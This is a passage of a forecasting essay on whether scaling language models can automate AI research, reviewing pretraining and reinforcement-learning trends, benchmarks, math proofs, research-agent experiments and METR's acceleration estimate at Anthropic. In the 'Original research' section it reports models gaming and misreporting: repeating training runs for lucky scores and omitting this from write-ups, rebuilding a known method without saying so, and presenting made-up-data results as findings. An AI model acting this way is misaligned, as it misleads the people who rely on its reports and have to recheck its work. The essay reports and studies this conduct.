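Under the usual rule for efficient training, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for a model ten times larger and ten times as much data. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic. The sceptic expected high-quality text to run out in 2024, and calculated that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that, if trends continued, developers would be training on roughly the whole stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

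That period has begun, and pretraining has sped up. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Anthropic measures its loss on different text. That loss fell by 0.034 in the 23 months to February 2025 and by 0.054 in the next 21 months, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's data. The Anthropic figures include an unreleased model.

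Someone who expected a shortage of text to stop progress by now should have thought this result unlikely. But OpenAI measures its loss on code, which is probably the easiest kind of text for a company to generate and check, so the result may not show whether other kinds are running short. The sample is also small. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Zvi doubts it.

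In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested how much data has mattered by training small models with different combinations of public datasets and model designs, one of each from several years between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, while better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han think the main driver of pretraining progress will stall if companies can't extend the supply of human text with synthetic data, meaning data that models generate, but they have no particular reason to expect a stall. They also suspect that larger models benefit less from carefully selected data, and their own largest runs used only 10^19 operations.

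### Reinforcement learning

The believer in Patel's debate expected reinforcement learning to become much more practical once models were good enough to succeed occasionally. If a model solves one problem in 100, a developer can reward its successes until it solves ten in 100, then 90, and then move on to harder problems. The sceptic objected that nobody had shown reinforcement learning could increase a model's underlying abilities rather than just bring out those it already had.

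The published losses now allow a rough test, because they describe models before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compares them with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI. Jared Kaplan is the company's chief science officer. 机器之心 gives these figures from the comparison:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
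|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Losses can be compared between models from the same company, but not between the two companies. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a much better loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Zvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining. Anyone who tracked only the loss would have missed this rapid improvement and concluded that progress had stalled.

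Part of that growth was cheap because reinforcement learning started as a small share of the training budget, and companies can't repeat that. Using ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total cost by 9% when it takes 1% of the budget, but makes the total 5.5 times as high when it takes half. It now takes about half or more, so from here it can grow only about as fast as the total budget.

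The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's capability trend became about twice as steep in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Neither company has sped up twice. The simplest explanation may be that both adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times, although others attribute Anthropic's change to AI helping with research. If nostalgebraist is right, forecasters shouldn't expect large-scale reinforcement learning to double the pace again.

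Progress could still continue if another input took over, and pretraining may have done so in 2026. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that progress on capability measures has sped up much less than the fall in OpenAI's loss. Perhaps returns to reinforcement learning fell, partly offsetting the improvement in pretraining. Or perhaps a given fall in loss now adds less ability than before. The second explanation would be stronger evidence against the paradigm being sufficient, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which is correct.

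### How much progress comes from algorithms

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the contribution of algorithms with a simple equation:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

*k* is the benefit from more compute with the same methods, and *b* is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models. The models within each family differed in size but shared a training recipe. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

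The best models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year in total, so algorithms account for about 54% of the progress and extra compute for the rest. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress would slow by a little less than half. Ho and colleagues' formula for converting capability into METR's time horizons implies that the doubling time would then lengthen from about four months to seven and a half, close to the pace before 2024.

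These estimates are very uncertain. The yearly fall in required compute could be from nothing to fiftyfold, depending on the Llama family. Progress at fixed compute ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the share of progress from algorithms could be less than a fifth or more than nine tenths.

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The limit that Sevilla and colleagues estimated for 2030 is 2,000 times higher than 10^26. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without exceeding 10^26 operations in any one run.

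This badly weakens the argument that progress must stop when companies can no longer afford bigger training runs. It is also evidence that the paradigm can scale, since scaling includes incremental improvements in method. But companies can still run short of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which is why Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's spending has grown fourfold a year even though its individual training runs are modest.

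Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling both labour and compute doubles the speed of progress. Doubling labour alone, whether with people or AI, raises it by 46%. The exponents behind these figures are assumptions, but researchers need to run experiments to find out which of their ideas work. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would probably improve more slowly than Ho and colleagues measured.

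Some algorithms also work better at larger scales, so part of what looks like algorithmic progress depends on growth in compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the 2026 methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. The company then tries the 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations. The 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match that result, so the gain at constant compute is only 2.5 times.

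Davidson thinks this bias is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute does not grow much in that time. Ho and colleagues' estimate is more exposed to the bias because their data cover several years of growth in compute. They also lack the data to test whether an improvement is equally valuable at every scale, so they assume that it is.

### The argument from timing

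If these limits let inputs grow quickly only until about 2030, an unusually large share of the paradigm's total scaling will happen in the next few years. A failure to automate AI research by 2030 to 2032 would then be strong evidence that the paradigm can't do it, while a failure by 2028 would be much weaker evidence.

An illustrative calculation shows how strong the evidence would be. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year until the end of 2030. Spending then stops growing, hardware still improves by 1.5 times a year, and algorithmic gains slow from threefold to twofold a year because extra compute for experiments is scarcer. Effective compute then grows threefold a year, or about half a factor of ten. The total growth by the end of 2036 is seven factors of ten, four of them before 2031. Suppose also that AI research becomes automated at some point along those seven factors if the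 sufficiency hypothesis is true, with every point equally likely, and never does if the insufficiency hypothesis is true. The forecaster starts with even odds on the two hypotheses.

| AI research not automated by the end of | Share of growth already used | Probability of sufficiency | Probability if the same growth were spread evenly to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 29% | 42% | 44% |
| 2030 | 57% | 30% | 38% |
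| 2032 | 71% | 22% | 29% |

The early burst of growth makes a failure by 2030 more informative, as the argument requires, but the evidence is only moderately strong. It is much stronger for someone who thinks automation is near. If sufficiency implied success within five factors of ten, failure by the end of 2030 would lower the probability of sufficiency to 17%, and failure by the end of 2032 would rule it out. People who now predict automated research within two or three years should therefore be prepared to change their minds substantially if it hasn't arrived by then.

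The same failure would count against indirect sufficiency, perhaps even more strongly, because that hypothesis requires AI to automate much of the research early enough to leave time to find and scale a successor by 2036.

A forecaster should expect algorithmic discoveries to come more slowly after 2030, but should not assume that they will stop. If algorithms instead kept improving sixfold a year and hardware 1.5-fold, effective compute would grow ninefold a year, and growth would barely slow after 2030. Tadepalli's model gives a reason to doubt this, since past algorithmic gains came while research compute was growing very quickly. But companies would own far more hardware in 2030 than they do now, and could keep running experiments on it for years.

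Companies might also slow down on purpose. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. If such limits hold, AI research might still not be automated in 2032 only because nobody had trained models that could do it, which would be very little evidence about the paradigm.

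The growth could also end early. If investors lost confidence in 2027, effective compute might grow only 1,000-fold by 2032 instead of 100,000-fold, and failure by then would be weaker evidence against the paradigm. Forecasters can allow for both problems by tying their predictions to effective compute as well as to a date. They might predict, for example, that AI research will be automated before effective compute has grown 100,000-fold from its 2026 level. A pause or a financial crash would then postpone the test instead of making the paradigm look like it had failed, though the measurement would be rough because it depends on uncertain estimates of algorithmic progress.

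## Testing for abilities the paradigm is said to lack

Many sceptics accept that companies can keep adding compute and improving algorithms for years, but doubt that this will give language models some human abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, doing original research, learning continually from experience, learning from a few examples, or coping with messy work. A forecaster can use such a doubt if it comes with a test that models are more likely to pass if the sceptics are wrong than if they are right.

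### Reasoning about unfamiliar problems

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 LessWrong essay, is a good example of choosing tests early. It asked whether language models could reason carefully, step by step, in unfamiliar situations. François Chollet, who designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC to measure this ability, believed they couldn't. He thought models only seemed to reason because they had seen so many problems that they could match a new one to an old one. If he was right, further scaling would never let them do an AI researcher's job.

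The essay relied on three kinds of tasks that models were failing: rearranging coloured blocks, planning trips and meetings, and solving ARC puzzles. Larger models were getting better at the blocks. But when researchers disguised the block problems by replacing the usual words with misleading or meaningless ones, even the largest models solved almost none. The author considered this the strongest evidence that scaling would not help, because the disguise stops a model from benefiting from similar problems in its training data. Among other forecasts, the author gave a 60% chance that the next generation of models, with a programming tool and repeated attempts, would solve 85% of the ARC puzzles.

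OpenAI then released o1-preview, an early model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It did much better on both the plain and the disguised blocks. The author added a note to the essay saying this should move readers significantly towards thinking language models can reason generally. In December 2024 another OpenAI model, o3, scored above 85% on the ARC puzzles, though it used an enormous amount of computation on each one.

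Suppose someone thought it equally likely that language models can or can't reason generally, and gave success on the disguised blocks a 50% chance if they can and a 10% chance if they can't. Seeing a model succeed would raise their probability that language models can reason generally to 83%. That may be too large a change, because the tests had flaws. The author admitted that some of the disguises were needlessly hard for language models because they went against ordinary English, for example by letting one object "feast" another. The versions that replaced words with random characters would have been almost unreadable for people too. A reader found that one of the meeting problems left out a travel time needed to solve it. Failing a flawed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, so passing it later is also weaker evidence that the model has gained it.

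The latest version of Chollet's benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small interactive environments without instructions. The player must work out the rules and act efficiently on first exposure. People solved every environment, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to Machine Heart. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% (The Algorithmic Bridge, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*).

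Part of the remaining gap came from the program that ran the test, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions from view. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a run that kept the reasoning and condensed the older material instead. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public environments rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. That score is still far below what people achieve, so ARC-AGI-3 in mid-2026 was evidence of a real but shrinking gap.

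### The mathematics of 2026

Models have improved most in mathematics. Tier 4 of FrontierMath is a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI designed to stay hard for years. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, guiding the approach until the model was well ahead. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, Naam also mentions an AI-generated proof from OpenAI that resolves the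 Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Both are Millennium Prize problems. The two groups in the 2023 disagreement project had put the chance of such a solution by 2030 at 10% and 20%, and it came about four years before that date. The answer could not have been in the model's training data, so the view that language models only rearrange that data has lost most of its remaining support.

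The results are weaker evidence about the four hypotheses. If a forecaster in 2023 had given such a proof a 30% chance under sufficiency and 10% under insufficiency, the proof would triple their odds of sufficiency. But a sceptic could consistently have expected language models to do well at mathematics, because companies can check proofs automatically and train on the results. LeCun and Byrnes both argue that language models lack something, but neither argument implies that the models can't prove theorems.

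### Original research

Most research questions don't come with a way to check the answer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI that closely resembles the "AI invents a training method" test used earlier as an illustration. The researchers chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They then asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper to each invent a technique that improved on a strong existing method. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access.

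GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after adjusting for how much its technique slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from methods it had already learned. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

Both models also reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score, and their reasoning shows that they recognised the problem. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Using such a researcher saves much less time if the employer has to recheck every result.

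The models may lack originality, but later runs suggest that they also have trouble carrying out an idea they already have. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch was finishing the study, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 could not match the published result even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. The test therefore measures the ability to carry out research as well as the ability to think of something new.

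SDPO is also a high standard for comparison. It became a paper because it worked, and many capable people given the same 3,000 hours would presumably have found nothing as good. Without results from human researchers on the same task, it is hard to tell how far below them the models are.

The failure should therefore move a forecaster only slightly. Suppose success by October 2026 had a 20% chance if the paradigm is sufficient and a 3% chance if it is not. A forecaster who began with a 50% probability that the paradigm is sufficient would then drop to about 45% after seeing no success. The earlier illustration set the deadline at the end of 2028, and most of the chance of success lies in the two years that remain.

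Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested open-ended research, which is harder to score. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and access to chips and the open web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's versions, a method Kirgis and colleagues call a "shadow evaluation". They gave one of the agent's papers a 2 and the other a 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

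The agent did all the engineering without help, and the directions it proposed were close to those the human authors had taken. It then tested its ideas on small datasets, many of them made up, and presented the negative results as findings. It abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. It spent less than half the money in each run. AI reviewers never accepted a draft in dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

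Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the usual alternative, anonymous peer review, has worse problems. NeurIPS once sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. Two AI systems had already got papers past reviewers in 2025, one at a workshop and the other at a major conference, so a forecaster who asked only whether an AI paper would be accepted somewhere would have had to answer yes.

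There are early signs of change inside the companies. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every core idea they identified behind the pretraining of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). One said their idea began working well only after Codex suggested a change. Those working on later training stages still credited every idea to people. This evidence is weak because it rests on a few recollections, but it concerns the ability that sceptics doubt most.

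### Learning from experience

Naam lists poor learning from ongoing experience among the main weaknesses of even the most powerful models. A new employee gets better at the job over several months, but a language model with frozen parameters can improve only through notes or other material that it reads again.

Epoch AI tested this with a complicated board game called Earthborne Rangers. Models played it repeatedly and kept notes on what they had learned, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that they improved with experience. The researchers then wrote out all the advice an experienced player could think of. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers benchmark*, this advice helped Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro achieve only 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives than they had after ten games, and all three remained far below the expert's 20. The models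 were evidently bad at using lessons as well as drawing them, much as the SDPO models struggled with an idea they already had.

Newer models can get better at a game even if no single model learns from playing it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. This progress between generations of models suggests that frequent retraining could partly substitute for continual learning, but it doesn't help a model that has to master one company's unusual procedures by next month.

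A more direct approach is to let a model change its own parameters. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues in which a model did this without any of the usual training tools. In the best of eight sessions, its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original parameters, so the gains didn't accumulate. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. A good future test would run twenty sessions in a row on different kinds of work and check whether the model kept improving without losing what it had learned.

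### Learning from few examples

The comparison between Waymo's cars and a learner driver combines the claim that AI systems need a vast amount of data in total, which is plainly true of language models, with the claim that they need a lot of *additional* data for each new skill. The second claim matters more for catastrophic risk, because a company only has to do the general training once.

Recent results count against the second claim. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 got much better at controlling robots even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. It scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Zvi notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that it also beat most systems built specifically for robots. The training data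 may still have included a lot of related material, and outsiders can't inspect it. But the results should have surprised sceptics who thought text-trained models would stay helpless in physical tasks.

Another test limits how many observations a model may make. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes an exercise in which an agent has to work out how an unknown material conducts heat. The agent starts with one experiment and may design four more. It also has a simulator, which may be wrong without the agent being told, for example because the real sample contains a glued joint. When the simulator lacked some of the real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 coped reliably at their default settings. To cope, a model has to notice from a few measurements that a trusted tool is wrong, which is much closer to doing science than answering exam questions is.

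Neither result closely matches the driving example. A more direct test would be to give a model and several people 50 hours each to practice a skill for which little training material exists, then compare their performance.

### Reliability in messy work

Marcus's complaint about unreliability matters because most jobs require reliability. Workers have to find the relevant information, work out what a colleague meant and notice when something has gone wrong.

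Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded them by the standards it applies to people. The leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task (2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as GPT-6 Astra, while Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two newer models scored about the same on Epoch's capability index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and preferred their own work to better work by people.

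A forecaster who looked only at whether a model met the standard would see no progress between October and November, even though the best average rose by 17 points. Many passes could arrive at once, as happened with earlier all-or-nothing scores. But the last few points might require judgement that models are acquiring slowly, in which case the average could stay at 90% for years without a single pass. Epoch's next few rounds should help distinguish between these possibilities.

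GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, tests models on long assignments in 11 fields. In one assignment, a model must find facts for a private equity deal among about 2,000 files. When GDPx launched in November, the best model completed 12% of the work, and nearly all models scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. Safety filters lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity and biology, so not every failure in those fields was due to a lack of ability. By the end of November, GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead, although Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, considered it bad at software engineering.

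The remaining weaknesses are getting harder to name. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI and says its failures are no longer simple errors. Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted. Poor judgement is much harder to test for than arithmetic mistakes, because two examiners may mark the same answer differently.

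### Is it all about checking answers?

The most common way to reconcile these results is to say that progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer. A company can train a model on millions of attempts if software scores them instantly, but not if an expert has to spend two days reading each one. Naam therefore expects superhuman AI in "highly verifiable" fields, but doesn't expect that to lead automatically to broad superintelligence.

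Two more experiments fit this reading. The company Prime Intellect asked agents to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, though no run produced a fundamentally new method. Anthropic had agents study how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision loses, while two human researchers recovered 23%.

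| Task | How the result is checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Software checks every step | Proved, with human guidance |
| Weak model supervising a strong one | Automatic score, training runs under two hours | Agents far ahead of two researchers |
| Training a small model in fewer steps | Automatic score | 81.7% of the way to the human record |
| Inventing a training method | Automatic score, but costly and noisy | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
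| Open research questions | Experts review a paper | Two rejections |
| Epoch's own work | Experts grade it | No model met the standard |

The invention test doesn't fit the simplest version of this reading, because it had an automatic score and the models still failed. Success seems to depend on how exact the check is and how much compute it takes. An agent that can do only a limited number of noisy training runs has to choose its experiments well and interpret them honestly, so it needs some of the judgement that an automatic score was supposed to replace.

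Other explanations fit the table too. The tasks at the bottom take longer and depend on more context, and companies may have worked less on them. To separate these explanations, someone could prepare the same research question in two versions of equal length. In one, the agent would get an automatic score after every attempt, and in the other it would get no feedback until experts reviewed the final paper. If ease of checking explains the pattern, agents should do far better in the first version. If they do equally badly in both, something else is limiting them.

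Repeated shadow evaluations would show whether the gap lasts. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run them regularly, using new unpublished papers each time, which makes the test hard to game. A forecaster might ask whether, by the end of 2027, the original authors will accept at least half of ten new papers by agents. For illustration, the chance might be 10% if weak checks are a lasting obstacle and 60% if models were only a generation or two short of the necessary judgement. Reaching that threshold would then lower the probability of a lasting obstacle from 50% to 14%, and missing it would raise the probability to 69%.

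An AI making a deep contribution to training methods would also be informative. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* examines who contributed what in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. People's deeper contributions include Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's parameters that cut training time by 21%. If an AI invented something comparable that also worked on large models, it would have done more than try many small variations.

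The obstacle may also be temporary because companies can try to build better checks. In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers already found many of the faults that experts found, so a developer might reward agents for satisfying AI reviewers. But the agents might then learn to get high ratings without doing better work, and Zvi says GPT-6.2 Astra is already very good at producing work that AI graders rate highly.

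### One sceptic's dated predictions

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, published unusually specific sceptical predictions in early 2025. They deserve attention because they include expected successes as well as failures.

| Prediction | What had happened by December 2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Training on checkable tasks won't meaningfully carry over to tasks without easy checks | Proofs and programming are far ahead of open-ended research | Mostly right so far |
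| Models will reliably fail outside the tasks they trained on | Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's robot score without explicit training | Too strong |
| Agents will handle only slightly longer tasks, at steeply rising cost | METR's time horizon doubled about every 3.6 months, while spending on compute also rose steeply | Wrong about length, unclear about cost |
| Pretraining will continue to improve, but with steep diminishing returns | OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before | Looks wrong |
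| AI models won't innovate on their own | Major new proofs, but no comparable advance in training methods | Mixed |

Ruthenis also made an explicit exception for mathematics, saying the consequences were unclear if AI solved it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore doesn't refute the forecast, but the exception made the forecast less informative from the start. A forecaster who gets credit for expecting progress in mathematics should get less credit for predicting that the paradigm would stall.

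The prediction about checkable tasks is the most impressive, since Ruthenis made it more than a year before the shadow evaluations. The experiments that followed give it some support, although nobody has yet shown that the gap will last. Ruthenis also expected rival views to lose their remaining probability by the end of 2025, which now looks overconfident. The broader forecast that AGI would probably not arrive before 2030 is still open. Most of the individual predictions lacked probabilities, as a reader pointed out at the time, so it's hard to say how much each miss should count.

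### Refining a hypothesis or moving the goalposts

When a model passes a sceptic's test, the sceptic usually proposes another. This can be honest, because the old test may have been a poor measure of the ability, and people often discover that only when a model passes it without being much more useful. Chollet's new puzzles are a fair replacement for the old ones because people found them easy, models were failing them when they came out, and anyone could see in advance what would count as success.

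The mistake is to give the new version of a hypothesis all the probability that the old one had. Suppose a forecaster has 25% on insufficiency: 15% on the view that language models can't reason about new problems at all, and 10% on the view that they can't do so without quick, exact checks. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis then rules out the first view. If the proof was equally likely under all the remaining views, the second view rises from 10% to about 12%, which is now the total for insufficiency. A forecaster who says "insufficiency always meant the second view" and stays at 25% gives that view about twice the probability it should have.

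A refinement should become more probable only if it correctly predicts something that rival hypotheses did not. The claim about checkable answers can do this if someone decides which tasks are checkable before seeing the results. Otherwise, when a model writes good legal advice, a defender can say that legal advice was checkable after all, since a company could have hired lawyers to grade it. If "checkable" includes whatever models have learned to do, no success can count against the claim.

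People who think the paradigm is sufficient need the same discipline, because almost any failure can be blamed on how the test was run. The ARC-AGI-3 case shows that this explanation can be tested. Researchers changed the program and reran the same model, and its score nearly tripled. Anyone who claims that better software would have got the agent's papers accepted can try it on the next unpublished paper. MINT Research notes that Kirgis and colleagues recorded their predictions before their agents started, and people who dispute their results could do the same before the next round.

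## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

AI can speed up AI research well before it can do that research alone, because an agent whose own papers get rejected can still be useful to a researcher who knows what to ask of it. The quantity to estimate is AI-attributable acceleration, the factor by which AI's contribution speeds up AI progress compared with a past rate.

A large factor would favor both sufficiency and indirect sufficiency over insufficiency, because both imply that AI becomes good at research. It does little to separate these two, because the companies mostly measure progress in language models. To tell them apart, someone would have to check whether AI also speeds up work on other designs, such as LeCun's world models. Even a large factor wouldn't refute insufficiency, since faster research might only bring language models to their ceiling sooner.

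### From automated tasks to faster progress

People cite four quantities as evidence of a speed-up: the share of research tasks that AI does, how much more one worker gets done, a company's total research labour, and the pace at which its models improve. Only a change in that pace is acceleration, and doubling any of the other three usually makes models improve much less than twice as fast.

If AI instantly does 20% of the work that used to fill a researcher's week, the researcher has only the other 80% left to do, and can get through 1/0.8, or 1.25, weeks' work in a week. If AI's share doubles to 40%, this rises to 1/0.6, or 1.67, which is only a third more. Even if AI did all the coding instantly, a researcher who used to spend half the week on other things could at most double their output.

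AI also helps some workers more than others. If it doubles the output of half the staff and does nothing for the rest, total labour rises by 50%. The extra labour has to share the same chips for experiments, so the table uses Tadepalli's model, in which the pace of research rises with labour to the power of 0.55.

| What doubles | Total research labour | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Share of every researcher's tasks that AI does, from 20% to 40% | +33% | +17% |
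| Productivity of half the staff | +50% | +25% |
| Total research labour | +100% | +46% |

In this model, AI would have to multiply total labour by about 3.5 to double the pace of AI research. The speedup would be larger if AI also chose better experiments and so wasted less compute.

The pace of AI progress can also nearly double without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, when models could still do little research themselves. Measuring acceleration caused by AI therefore requires evidence that AI caused the change in pace, as well as evidence that the pace changed.

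### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined internal data that few outsiders had seen. METR's list of this material, quoted by Zvi, includes test scores for unreleased models, past efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcounts, and documents on research that AI had done autonomously. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff members, though some especially sensitive topics were off limits. METR accepts no payment for such work (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), but AI companies give it free use of their models.

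The main public analysis uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

This result depends partly on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. The company had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

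METR's overall best guess is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. According to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, most of the project's staff hold this view, but considerable disagreement remains within the team.

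METR gives reasons why the estimate could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates have recently risen again, and because the index has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR says that much of the removed evidence had several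 plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

### Did the pace really double?

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently. As Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises his argument, Anthropic's model Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually produce a one-off jump in ability. If we allow for such a jump, the pace of improvement since October 2025 is only about 1.4 times the earlier pace.

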